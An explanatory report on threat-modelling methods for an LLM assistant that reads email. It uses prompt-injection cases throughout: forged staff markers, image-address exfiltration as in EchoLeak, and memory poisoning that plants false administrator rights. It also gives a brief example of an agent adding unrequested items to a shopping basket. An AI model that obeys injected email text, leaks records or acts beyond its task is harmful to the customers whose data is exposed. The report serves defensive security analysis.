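The cases involve five kinds of behaviour that are easy to overlook because the documentation presents them as ordinary features or routine advice.

| Behaviour | How the documentation may present it | Cases | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive defaults | As a recommended setting, or not at all | Readable memory files; network access for Claude's sandbox | What an unchanged installation can read, write and contact |
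| Allowed destinations | As a short list of approved domains | Uploads through Anthropic's API; EchoLeak | What an attacker with their own account could do at each address |
| Automatic loading | As a way to share settings or save time | Claude Code's hooks and MCP servers; images in Copilot's answers | What the software loads before the user agrees, and who can change it |
| Silent persistence | As personalisation | MemoryTrap; "Summarize with AI" links | Which content can cause a write, and whether the user sees it |
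| Duties left to the developer or user | As advice to validate, monitor or review | Path checks in the memory tool; watching Claude's sandbox | Who does this work, and how the company would notice if they stopped |

Most of the flaws required more than one of these behaviours. The leak through Anthropic's API, for instance, depended on a default setting, an approved address and the assumption that the user would be watching. A team that reviews each setting separately may find them all acceptable, so it should also trace private data through the system and note every documented feature that could move the data closer to an outsider.

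Based on EchoLeak, the example company could add this entry: "A stranger who can email the company, while staff read answers in a browser that loads outside images, can make the assistant put customer details in an image address, which discloses the records without a call to the email function." The company would control this threat by blocking outside images. To test the control, it would have the assistant produce a harmless image link to a server the company owns, then check that the server receives no request.

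## Methods for deriving threats from a system description

An analyst can see how a documented setting led to a flaw once the flaw has been reported, but finding the threat beforehand requires a procedure for examining settings with no reported problems. The main methods differ in their starting points and in the documents they need.

| Method | Starting point | Documentation it needs |
|---|---|---|
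| STRIDE by element | Each part of a data flow diagram | Guides and configuration files that show what each part does and who runs it |
| Attack trees | Something the attacker wants | The same documents, plus evidence of how often each step works |
| Catalogues | Threats that others have recorded | A list of features detailed enough to rule entries in or out |
| MAESTRO | The layers of an AI system | Descriptions of every layer, including those a supplier runs |
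| STPA | Losses the company can't accept | Who can order each action, and what feedback they get |
| Formal properties | A definition of a secure action | Exact permissions, and the origin of every input |

### The example assistant as a diagram

In this worked example, the company runs a downloaded model on its own server, so it can inspect the tokenizer. The program that handles its notes copies the design of Anthropic's memory tool. Context assembly is the part of the application that joins the company's rules, the staff member's request and any emails, records and notes into one prompt.

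| Data flow | From | To | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | Customer or stranger (external party) | Inbox (data store) | Public to company |
| Request | Staff (external party) | Context assembly (process) | Staff to application |
| Email text | Inbox | Context assembly | A stranger's text to the company's prompt |
| Customer record | Records (data store) | Context assembly | Private data to the model's input |
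| Prompt | Context assembly | Tokenizer, then model (processes) | Text of mixed origin to token numbers |
| Tool call | Model | Email tool, record lookup or notes handler (processes) | Model output to code with the company's privileges |
| Outgoing email | Email tool | Customer | Company to public |
| Stored note | Memory store (data store) | Context assembly | One session to another |
| Answer | Application | Staff member's browser (process) | Application to a program that may load outside images |

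A diagram of the company's computers would omit several of these boundaries, because the flows that cross them start and end on the same server. In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) drew eight trust boundaries in a healthcare assistant and assumed that flows inside a boundary were secure. If the example company drew one boundary around its server and made the same assumption, it would skip the flow from context assembly to the tokenizer, where part of an email can turn into a message from staff. Boundaries therefore need to separate text by different authors as well as different machines.

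If the model were rented, the tokenizer would be on the supplier's side of a boundary, and questions to the supplier would replace some of the tests below.

### STRIDE, element by element

Each of STRIDE's six classes describes a kind of harm. Spoofing is pretending to be someone else, and tampering is changing data or code without permission. Repudiation is denying an action when there is no proof of it. Information disclosure is exposing data to people who shouldn't see it, denial of service is making a system unavailable to its users, and elevation of privilege is gaining rights one shouldn't have.

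The analyst takes each element of the diagram in turn and asks how each class of threat could apply to it. In the usual version, all six classes apply to processes. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to data stores and data flows, and repudiation also applies to data stores used to record events. Only spoofing and repudiation apply to external parties.

The tokenizer, context assembly and email tool are processes. The memory store is a data store, and repudiation applies to it because staff may need to find out where a note came from.

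| | Tokenizer | Context assembly | Email tool | Memory store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Part of an email becomes a marker that opens a staff message | An email pasted into a user message looks like a request from staff | The recipient has an address very like the customer's | |
| Tampering | A setting changes how the tokenizer divides text | A long attachment pushes out the company's rules | The text changes between approval and sending | A false note replaces a true one |
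| Repudiation | A text log can't show which tokens the model received | Nobody can tell which text was in the prompt | The log shows the email but not whose text prompted it | A note has no recorded source |
| Information disclosure | None found | One customer's record stays in the prompt during work for another | A record goes to an outsider | A note about one customer appears in another's session |
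| Denial of service | Unusual text produces far more tokens than its length suggests | An attachment exceeds the context window | Mass sending gets the company's address blocked | Useless notes fill the store |
| Elevation of privilege | A stranger gains the authority of staff | A stranger's instruction runs with staff permissions | The tool can write to addresses that staff may not use | |

Some cells describe the same event. A forged marker is spoofing from the staff member's point of view and elevation of privilege from the company's. The team needs only one entry for it, since the classes are meant to help find threats.

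An analyst can't fill in these cells from the checklist alone. Someone who hasn't read how the software shortens text won't think of a long attachment when they see "tampering with context assembly". Connecting each threat to a documented assumption also shows the team what to test.

| Threat | Documented assumption | Test | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email forges a staff message (tokenizer) | The splitting option covers every token that marks structure | Encode the text of each added token with the option on and list those that stay whole | Encode outside text separately, without the scan for reserved tokens |
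| Investigators can't reconstruct the model's input (tokenizer) | The text log is a complete record | Log a reserved marker and a split one, then try to tell them apart | Log token numbers for outside text |
| An attachment removes the rules (context assembly) | The software shortens text only when asked, and from the end chosen in the settings | Send an overlong harmless attachment and look for the rules in the prompt | Refuse overlong input |
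| An email's instruction runs with staff permissions (context assembly) | The model treats tool results as data | Put harmless instructions in test emails and count how often the model follows them | Reduce the session's permissions once it has read outside mail |
| A record goes to an outsider (email tool) | The application runs every call to the tool | Request an email to an unlisted address and check that the code blocks it | Send records only to the address in the customer database |
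| A false note replaces a true one (memory store) | `create` returns an error if the file exists | Try to replace a note with each of the other commands too | Keep old versions, and reject writes in sessions that read outside mail |
| A note reaches another customer's session (memory store) | Paths stay inside the customer's directory | Request a neighbouring directory with a similar name | Resolve the path and compare whole directory names |

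Two of these assumptions are known to be unreliable, because the splitting option misses some tokens and a model's treatment of tool results is only a tendency. Neither should be the only control against a threat.

STRIDE covers only what is on the diagram. If the team had left the browser off it, they could have filled in every cell and still missed the image leak used in EchoLeak. The method also produces a long, unranked list and doesn't show how one threat leads to another.

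### A poisoned email as an attack tree

An attack tree starts with an attacker's goal. The analyst lists what would have to happen for the attacker to achieve it, then breaks each item down until the team can test or estimate every part. Some items are steps that must all succeed, and others are alternatives.

In this tree, the attacker wants a customer's record to reach an outside address. The figures are invented, and each is the chance that a step succeeds if all the earlier steps have.

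1. The poisoned email gets past the filter (0.5).
2. The model follows the email's instruction and looks up the record (0.1).
3. The record leaves the company in at least one of two ways:
   - The email tool sends it to the attacker (0.1).
   - The assistant puts it in an image address, and the browser loads the image (0.1).

The attacker needs only one of the two ways out. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 minus the chance that both fail:

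1 − (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.19

All three numbered steps have to succeed, so the team multiplies their chances:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.0095, or about 1 per cent

An attack-defence tree adds controls to the steps they affect. Blocking outside images removes one way for data to get out and lowers the total to 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 per cent. A rule in the email tool that completely blocks unlisted addresses has the same effect on the total. Either control alone roughly halves the risk in this example, and using both closes this path.

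A chance of 1 per cent sounds small, but a stranger can send many emails. If each attempt has the same chance p and doesn't affect the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

For p = 0.01 and n = 100, this gives 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.63, or about 63 per cent.

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. If 1 per cent of wordings always work and the rest never do, sending one randomly chosen wording 100 times gives only a 1 per cent chance of success. The attacker would need 100 separately chosen wordings to reach 63 per cent. The success rate may also change, since an attacker can learn from failures and the company can block a sender or update its filter.

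The Gray Swan results for Claude Opus 4.5 show that the formula can be far off. Given the success rate of 4.7 per cent for one attempt, it predicts 99 per cent after 100 attempts, but the measured rate was 63 per cent. A likely reason is that some test scenarios were much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts kept failing on the same ones.

The arithmetic is therefore better for comparing controls than for forecasting a breach. The team can try a low and a high value for each step and check whether the same control still helps most.

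A tree also covers only the goals and routes that someone thinks of. This one assumes that the email and the leak occur in the same session. If the email can plant a note for a later session, the tree needs another branch in which the instruction does not pass through the filter on the day it takes effect.

### How two healthcare studies ranked risks

In March 2026 Nagaraja and Bahsi published two studies that used trees to rank risks. Both studies examined a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, reads health records and calls outside tools. The researchers started from their earlier STRIDE analysis and grouped the threats under three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records and disrupting access.

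The first study scored each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two scores. It published detailed results only for interference with medical procedures.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication recommendations | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's information mixed with another's | 3 | 3 | 9 |

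The likelihood score was meant to reflect the attacker's easiest route. For misdiagnosis this was direct prompt injection, which Nagaraja and Bahsi thought needed little technical skill and no medical knowledge. Causing unauthorised procedures usually also required a weakness in the software that coordinates tasks. The researchers rated that weakness at 2 to 3 and prompt injection at 4, then gave unauthorised procedures a 3. If they had chosen 2, the risk score would have been 8, below that for mixing patients' information. The ranking is therefore sensitive to small differences in judgement, and the researchers had yet to check it with healthcare and security experts.

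Their second study used attack-defence trees and borrowed scores from known software flaws. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, matched each attack step to a published flaw and took four factors from its CVSS rating:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

E, for exploitability, measures how easy the step is. AV reflects how close the attacker must get to the system, AC how complex the attack is, PR what privileges the attacker needs, and UI whether a legitimate user has to do something. An attack that anyone can easily carry out over the internet scores 3.89, the maximum.

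The researchers gave a set of alternative steps the highest score among them, because an attacker will choose the easiest, and a set of required steps the lowest, because the hardest step limits the attack. They added the impact only at the top of the tree. For prompt injection, the easiest way to gain control of the input and the injection itself both scored 3.89. Adding an impact of 3.60 gives 7.49, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5.

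The CVSS rules don't combine routes and steps the way probabilities do. In the poisoned email example, a second way out raised the chance from 0.1 to 0.19, but under these rules a second route of equal difficulty adds nothing to the score. A chain of ten difficult steps can also score the same as a single difficult step.

The scores barely separated the risks. Of the 15 branches in the three trees, 13 scored 7.5. Most were assumed to be easy to attack over a network, and every goal had an impact of the same size, so the formula had little left to distinguish. Nagaraja and Bahsi warn that equal scores don't mean equivalent risks and suggest looking at how much each score falls after adding controls. For prompt injection, they found:

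| Controls | Exploitability | Final score | Cost level (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 | |
| Protect users' computers | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Protect every way of gaining control of the input | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Put guardrails on prompts | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Protect every way in and require human approval | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Human approval doesn't lower the score further in the last row because protecting the entry points has already lowered it to 1.62. The comparison may help a team avoid adding two controls that achieve the same reduction. Logging and alerts don't affect the score because they help the company respond to attacks but don't make any attack harder.

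The order of these controls would be different for the example company. In the healthcare tree, an attacker must first gain control of the input, for instance by stealing an account or abusing a legitimate one. A stranger who emails the example company needs no account, so better logins would leave that route at 3.89. By the study's formulas, guardrails with human approval would then lower the final score to 5.3, and approval would contribute to the reduction. A team that uses this method therefore has to build a tree for its own system.

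### Catalogues of known threats

A catalogue lets the team use other people's discoveries. The analyst goes through the entries, decides which apply and rewrites each of those as a threat to a particular element. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the ten entries of the August 2026 edition in order:

1. prompt injection
2. sensitive information disclosure
3. excessive agency
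4. supply chain risks
5. data and model poisoning
6. unbounded consumption
7. misinformation
8. hidden context exposure
9. vector and embedding weaknesses
10. improper output handling

For the example assistant, excessive agency could mean that the email tool can send messages to any address, and improper output handling could mean that the browser loads images from the model's answers. Vector and embedding weaknesses don't apply because the model opens its notes by file name rather than searching them by similarity. Recording why an entry doesn't apply is useful because the entry may become relevant if the company changes the memory system.

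The order of the list needn't match the company's priorities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third time, although there were relatively few recorded cases. The small number of cases could mean that such attacks are rare or that victims seldom recognise or report them. The high ranking seems right either way for an assistant that reads email from strangers.

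OWASP's separate list for agentic applications, first published in December 2025, fits the example assistant more closely. It has entries for hijacking an agent's goal, misusing its tools and poisoning its memory. ATLAS, a public knowledge base from the US research organisation MITRE, groups attack techniques by the attacker's aim at each stage, such as gaining access or getting data out. This helps a team find missing branches in an attack tree. According to OWASP (2026), the new LLM list includes mappings to ATLAS and to the agentic list, so a team can move between them without matching the entries itself.

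An analyst also needs a way to narrow down the many threats on record. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 works on attacks and defences and relates the threats to design choices such as where prompts come from and what resources the model can reach. The example company would look first at threats involving outside text and access to private records. It could set aside most threats to continuous learning, since its model doesn't train on the emails it reads.

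Catalogues mainly miss threats that are new or specific to one product. For example, a catalogue may have an entry on prompt injection, but someone has to read the configuration to find out that the company's tokenizer does not split the markers around tool results.

### MAESTRO's layers

MAESTRO, which Ken Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance in 2025, divides an AI system into seven layers. The analyst lists the threats to each layer, looks for attacks that move between layers, and then ranks the results and chooses controls.

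| Layer | In the example assistant |
|---|---|
| Foundation models | The downloaded model and its tokenizer |
| Data operations | Emails, customer records and notes |
| Agent frameworks | Context assembly and the code that handles tool calls |
| Deployment and infrastructure | The company's server and network |
| Evaluation and observability | Tests and logs |
| Security and compliance | Permission checks and data protection duties, which affect every other layer |
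| Agent ecosystem | Outside tools and agents, such as the courier's parcel tracker |

This list shows parts that the diagram left out. The company's logs, for instance, contain customer details and could be a target. An attacker who can alter them could also hide a theft. Working through the layers also leads the team to ask where the model file came from and whether anyone checked it after downloading it.

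OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against agents, calls MAESTRO a comprehensive extension of STRIDE and recommends that practitioners consider it. The guide doesn't follow a particular method, partly because OWASP thinks a methodology can put newcomers off. MAESTRO also covers ordinary software threats, which OWASP left to its other guides.

The layers show where to look for threats more than how to identify them. Two analysts could agree that notes belong to data operations and still disagree about what could go wrong with them, so the team might apply STRIDE within each layer. The team also has to follow attacks across layers. A poisoned email starts in the data layer, passes through the agent framework and may end in an outside service. If the team lists threats separately for each layer, the three lists could each contain part of this attack without anyone connecting them.

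### STPA and unsafe control actions

Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to prevent accidents in complex systems such as aircraft. It assumes that an accident can happen even if every component works as designed. Many prompt injections also cause harm this way, when the application correctly runs a harmful tool call.

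STPA has four steps:

1. Decide which losses matter and which conditions could lead to them. For the company, one loss is the disclosure of a customer's record, and one dangerous condition is a record addressed to the wrong person.
2. Draw who controls what. Staff instruct the assistant, the assistant orders the email tool to send, and each receives some feedback.
3. Examine each order for ways in which it could be unsafe.
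4. Work out why someone or something would give that order, or why the system would carry it out wrongly.

The third step uses four standard questions. For the order to send an email, they might produce these answers:

| Question | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Could it be harmful not to give the order? | The assistant never tells the customer that someone has requested a change of address |
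| Could it be harmful to give it? | The assistant sends a record to an address that isn't the customer's |
| Could the timing or order be wrong? | The assistant sends the email before staff approve it |
| Could it stop too soon or go on too long? | The assistant keeps answering an automatic reply |

The assistant might send the record to the wrong address because of a false note, or because an earlier summary dropped the customer's correction, which could happen without any attacker. Perhaps the staff member could have stopped it but saw only "email sent", without the recipient. The team could then require the code to check the address before each email and the screen to display that address.

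STPA requires documentation of feedback and authority, which API guides often spread over several pages. For example, a team would have to find out whether an approval persists after compaction and whether the application reports a failed tool call to the model.

Because the method focuses on orders and feedback, it can easily miss a leak that involves neither, such as memory files that other accounts on the server can read or response times that reveal another customer's prompt.

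### Formal security properties for agents

The methods above help an analyst think of threats, but they don't define exactly when an agent's action is insecure. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, attempt this with four properties:

- **Task alignment:** the user's task is allowed, and the agent's work as a whole still serves it.
- **Action alignment:** the next action serves the task.
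- **Source authorisation:** the instructions behind the action come from an authenticated source, such as a logged-in user.
- **Data isolation:** information goes only from sources to destinations that the permissions allow.

Siu and colleagues define indirect prompt injection as an action that an unauthenticated source caused and that doesn't serve the user's task. The same instruction can therefore be harmless or an attack depending on the context. If a user asks an assistant to summarise their inbox and an email tells it to send out customer data, sending the data meets both conditions. Following a recipe's instruction to set the oven to a certain temperature meets only the first, because it serves the user's request for help with the recipe.

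In words, their full definition is:

secure = (the task is allowed and the work so far serves it) and (the action serves the task) and (every source of instructions is authenticated **or** the action serves the task) and (every data flow is permitted)

The third condition has no effect. The second already requires the action to serve the task, so the third is true whenever the second is. As a result, the formula conflicts with one of the researchers' examples, in which a recipe page tells a shopping agent which payment card to use. They count this as a violation because only the user should choose the card, even though paying serves the task. The formula would accept it as long as the data flows were permitted.

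The example company could have the same problem. Suppose a customer's email asks for an invoice to be sent to a new address, and staff have told the assistant to deal with the email. Sending the invoice serves the task, so the formula blocks it only if the permissions rule out the new address. The company needs a stricter rule that the assistant never uses text from outside the company to decide who receives a record.

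Checking the four properties requires determining which inputs caused an action, where they came from and whether the action serves the task. Siu and colleagues use the term "oracles" for functions that would provide this information, and they don't claim that anyone can build them perfectly. Finding out which input caused a model's action is an unsolved research problem. A second language model can judge whether an action serves the task, but an attacker may mislead that model too.

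Data isolation is the most practical of the four properties for the company, because ordinary code can record that a value came from a particular customer's file and check where it is going. This tracking is harder once the model has rewritten the value in a note. The researchers found that few existing defences address data isolation, and that most benchmarks can't detect violations across sessions because they clear the agent's memory between tasks.

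An example of memory poisoning supports Zep's rule that memory should never serve as permission to act. In the example, a document plants the claim that a user has temporary administrator rights, and the agent later acts as if the claim were true. The company should therefore keep its permissions somewhere the model can't write to.

The four properties leave out attacks on availability, so they wouldn't reveal the overlong attachment that stops the assistant from working. They also don't fully cover several agents working together, or actions that are harmless alone but dangerous in combination, such as copying a private file into a folder and later opening the folder to everyone. Siu and colleagues matched the attacks in 87 papers to these properties, but they don't claim the list is complete.

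### Whether STRIDE needs new categories

OWASP writes that established methods such as STRIDE "must be expanded or mapped to AI vulnerabilities", but does not say which is better. ASTRIDE expands STRIDE with a seventh class for attacks specific to AI agents, and also automates the analysis. Nagaraja and Bahsi kept STRIDE's six classes and used OWASP's list and ATLAS to work out what each could mean for a language model.

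The best argument for a new threat class is that the old names can mislead. An engineer who sees "tampering" will probably think of someone altering a file or a message in transit, and might overlook a poisoned email, which changes the assistant's behaviour without altering either. A class named after AI agents would at least prompt the engineer to consider such attacks.

However, the existing classes describe harms, whereas "AI agent attack" describes a cause, so a poisoned email that leaks a record would belong to both the new class and information disclosure. The worked example fitted into the six existing classes, but filling in the table took knowledge of tokenizers and context windows, which neither those classes nor a seventh would provide.

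STRIDE has a gap where no attacker is involved. Siu and colleagues describe a cooking assistant that is supposed to order ingredients but also puts a new pan in the basket because the recipe recommends one. Nobody has attacked the assistant, and none of STRIDE's six classes describes the problem well. STPA's questions and the task alignment property cover it, but a class for attacks wouldn't.

The example company would only need to write an interpretation beside each class. Tampering would include any text that changes what the model does, and spoofing would include any text that the model could mistake for a message from staff. The team could then add a separate question about harmful actions that nobody intended. Only a test with real analysts can show whether they find more threats with this approach or with a seventh class.

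## Studies of analysts, diagrams and methods

Most tests with real analysts used conventional software, and most of the analysts were students. These tests measure how many threats trained beginners find and which materials help them. A study from July 2026 applies three newer methods to a company's LLM system.

### How many threats students find with STRIDE

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015), asked 57 master's students to analyse a digital publishing system for newspapers. The students worked in teams, usually of four. They had Microsoft's catalogue of threats for each STRIDE class and about 50 pages of system documentation, including business goals, 30 use cases and architecture diagrams. Security experts then marked the teams' reports using two measures:

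precision = correct threats reported ÷ all threats reported

recall = correct threats reported ÷ all threats that applied

The study ran for three years. In the third year the system already had some security controls, and the teams drew much larger diagrams.

| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Teams (students) | 10 (41) | 4 (16) |
| Average diagram size | 14.3 elements | 47.25 elements |
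| Average time per team | 25.1 hours | 73.75 hours |
| Correct threats per hour, without writing them up | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 81% | 76% |
| Recall | 36% | 31% |

In the first two years, the average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. The students rated the method easy or normal in difficulty, and the researchers had the impression that the students didn't realise how much they had missed. Analysts' confidence is therefore a poor basis for answering "Did we do a good job?"

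The teams' results varied widely around the averages. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, but also reported 15 incorrect ones. Another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent more hours didn't find more correct threats.

The teams missed more denial of service threats than any other kind, almost three for every one they found. The researchers looked for particular threats that the teams kept forgetting, both in this class and in information disclosure, but saw none. The teams seemed overwhelmed by the length of the catalogue. If teams miss threats largely by chance, a second team working separately should help. With a recall of 36 per cent each and fully independent results, two teams would together find 1 − 0.64 × 0.64 ≈ 59 per cent of the threats. Real teams would probably do worse, because some threats are hard for everyone to see.

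The experts accepted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry in Microsoft's catalogue. They would have counted a real threat outside the catalogue as an error, and a team couldn't lose marks for missing one. This matters for LLM applications, where a threat may depend on one product's configuration and so be missing from the catalogue.

Every team also had the same method and the same documentation, so the study can't show how much either contributed. There is weak evidence that the method helped. The third-year teams wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. At first they assumed that the system had some form of login, and afterwards they asked for hard-to-guess credentials, protected channels and sessions that time out. But by then they had also spent much more time with the system.

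### Whether the choice of method matters

*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared analysing each element of a diagram separately with analysing each interaction between elements. Mbaka (2025) summarises the work in a talk, *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment*, and reports no significant difference in productivity or precision.

The order of the work may matter more. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two techniques in industry, one that considers risk first and one that considers it last. Productivity was similar, but the participants who started with risk found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in more detail whether each was feasible. The others found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished earlier. A simple count of threats would not have shown this difference.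 If the example company has only an afternoon, it should probably start with the loss it fears most, the disclosure of customer records.

Threat counts can also mislead if nobody checks the threats. Scandariato and colleagues cite an experiment in which 63 students tended to find more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases, which are short accounts of how someone could abuse a function. The experimenters didn't assess whether the threats were correct.

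### Diagrams and written descriptions

In *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) asked 24 master's students questions about two similar Java applications, each made up of many small services. The students had the source code and a short written description of both applications, but a data flow diagram of only one.

The average score was 4.79 out of 9 without the diagram and 6.75 with it, and the work took about the same time. Students improved most at listing a service's outgoing connections, because they could follow the arrows in the diagram, while finding the connections in the code required some knowledge of the Java libraries.

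These questions were about facts, such as which service handled authorisation, rather than threats. An analyst needs such facts but still has to work out what could go wrong. The diagrams were also unusually detailed. A program had extracted them from the source code, labelled ports, encryption and other properties, and linked each item to the lines of code that proved it. Schneider and colleagues had removed the applications' original documentation. The gain may therefore come from the information in the labels as much as from the drawing, and a team that sketches boxes and arrows on a whiteboard has little reason to expect the same improvement.

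Students who used the links in at least four of the six tasks scored about four times as high for the evidence behind their answers as those who used them less. The more careful students may have chosen to use the links, which would explain part of the difference. Even so, the result is a good reason to put the source of each documented assumption beside the element it describes.

Diagrams helped less in experiments where students judged threats that somebody else had listed. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 98 students in two countries a mixture of real and fabricated threats. Adding a data flow diagram to a sequence diagram, which shows the order of messages between parts of a system, had no significant effect on how well the students told real threats from fabricated ones. However, the students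 considered the data flow diagram more useful when they also had a sequence diagram.

Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, designed a follow-up study with four groups. All four had a written description of the system and of each threat. One group also had a data flow diagram, another had advice from a language model, a third had both, and the fourth had neither. Mbaka summarises the results as showing that having some extra material was no better than having none, and that having both kinds was no better than having one. Participants considered some of the text, such as the threat descriptions, more useful.

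In one of the fabricated threats, an attacker without an account could submit code to a project on GitHub. Mbaka and Tuma class this as false because GitHub lets a project's owner set rules that protect parts of the project from changes. A data flow diagram wouldn't normally show these rules, so it might not help an analyst who doesn't already know about the feature. The explanation also holds only if the owner has set the rules, so it rests on a documented assumption, and somebody should check the default.

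The two groups' results are compatible. Schneider and colleagues' students needed facts that the diagram contained, while in the other experiments the diagram may have added little to what the students already had. Earlier research that Mbaka and Tuma cite found tables and graphics equivalent for assessing security risks. Labunets concluded in a doctoral thesis on risk assessment methods that visual models can make a method seem easier to use but less useful. The information an analyst receives therefore seems to matter more than whether it comes as a drawing or text. In the example company's diagram, labels such as "contains strangers' text" and "supplier runs this tool" would probably help more than a neater layout.

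### Assumptions that remove threats

Analysts also decide what they don't need to examine. In *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021) collected 96 threat models of one system, a service that produces and delivers documents such as invoices. Students wrote 91 of the models and experts wrote 5. The models contained 640 written assumptions in total.

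Of the students' assumptions, 58 per cent served to exclude threats, 24 per cent explained why a threat applied, and 16 per cent affected a threat's priority. Of the experts' assumptions, 74 per cent served to exclude threats, although the experts made only 38 in total.

About 70 per cent of the students' assumptions and 58 per cent of the experts' stated only a condition, such as "passwords are encrypted", without explaining what it meant for the threats. Only about 9 per cent of all the assumptions referred to an attacker's abilities or motives, even indirectly.

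Van Landuyt and Joosen kept invalid assumptions in their data because they were studying how people use assumptions, not whether the assumptions were true. Their figures therefore don't measure how many real threats the analysts wrongly excluded. Participants had only two and a half hours and considered four of the six STRIDE classes, which may have encouraged them to narrow their analysis.

A team can likewise exclude threats because of a sentence in a supplier's manual. It should record each excluded threat next to the assumption that justified excluding it, so that someone can restore the threat if the assumption stops being true. Van Landuyt and Joosen describe a template by Shostack that also covers what happens if the assumption is wrong and who is following it up.

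### Three newer methods in one company

In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried methods designed for AI on a system much like the example assistant. The system belongs to a small or medium-sized company, reads customers' emails and PDF attachments, and writes market reports tailored to each customer. It has 10 processes (3 assisted by language models), 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external parties. The company rents its models through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service.

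The researchers searched the literature in June 2025 and narrowed 337 papers down to 8, from which they chose three methods:

- **The AI-as-a-Service framework** lists STRIDE threats for four groups of assets: data, models, environment and processes.
- **ADMIn** starts from attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
- **ThreatFinderAI** adds items such as prompts and pre-trained models to the diagram, and its software draws on outside catalogues, including ATLAS, to suggest threats.

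They applied all three to four processes that they describe as aided by generative AI, and to the data flows in and out of those processes. Their count for the whole system includes only three such processes. They then checked which categories in OWASP's list for LLM applications the resulting threats covered. They used the edition before the August 2026 one, so the order and some names differ from the current list.

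| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Not covered | 4 processes | 4 processes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 4 processes | 3 outgoing flows | 4 processes, 3 outgoing flows |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 processes, 5 incoming flows | 4 processes, 5 incoming flows | 5 incoming flows, 3 outgoing flows |
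| Improper output handling | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Excessive agency | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| System prompt leakage | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Unbounded consumption | 2 processes | 2 processes | 2 processes |

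The AI-as-a-Service framework covered three of the nine applicable categories, and the other two methods covered four each. All three methods together would have missed five categories. Two of these, excessive agency and supply chain risks, are now third and fourth on OWASP's list.

The gap in supply chain risks arose because none of the methods had symbols or catalogue entries for outside components such as third-party software libraries. The example company would have a similar problem with the courier's MCP server.

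Some of the gaps may come from how the researchers made the comparison. The AI-as-a-Service framework includes attacks that use manipulated input to change a model's behaviour, which is close to prompt injection, but the researchers deliberately left a category blank when the match wasn't clear. They also looked only at the processes aided by AI, which excluded most of the programs that receive a model's output. Harm from improper output handling often occurs in those programs, such as the browser in EchoLeak.

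The table doesn't show how many real weaknesses each method found, because the researchers had no independent list of threats to this system and didn't test whether an attack would work. They also didn't apply ordinary STRIDE for comparison, so the study doesn't show whether methods made for AI do better than STRIDE's original six classes used with good notes.

Seven members of the company's development team then rated statements about the methods on a six-point scale from "completely disagree" to "completely agree". The statements covered seven topics, including whether the method found important threats, found threats the team would have missed, suggested clear remedies and would take little effort to use.

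ThreatFinderAI had the highest average on all seven. The AI-as-a-Service framework scored higher than ADMIn for finding relevant threats, finding threats the team would have missed, suggesting remedies and fitting into existing work, and about the same for effort. ADMIn may have scored lower because much of it concerns attacks on a company's own models, and this company has none. All three methods got their lowest scores for threats that involve people's behaviour, such as trusting a model's output too much.

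The developers had not used any of the methods they rated. They had read the researchers' report, which described each method, its results and its coverage of the OWASP categories. Their effort scores are therefore guesses. Their preference for ThreatFinderAI also isn't independent support for the table, because they had already seen the coverage results.

The developers' comments may be more informative than their scores. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team wouldn't have noticed on its own that data could leak through cloud services. This team had built a system that reads strangers' email, so even competent developers can evidently be unaware of a basic threat. To make the methods usable, the developers said they wanted templates, a short training session and a link to their task tracker.

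### What practitioners report

Surveys of practitioners give a broader picture but less detail about any one system. In 2024, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues published a survey of 271 people who worked with AI in industry. They compared how these people used AI with the conditions that researchers assume for six well-studied attacks. All six attacks were relevant in practice, but researchers often assumed that the attacker had more information than an outsider usually has. The survey appeared a few months before MCP and mainly covered attacks on the models themselves. Indirect prompt injection can require much less information than those attacks.

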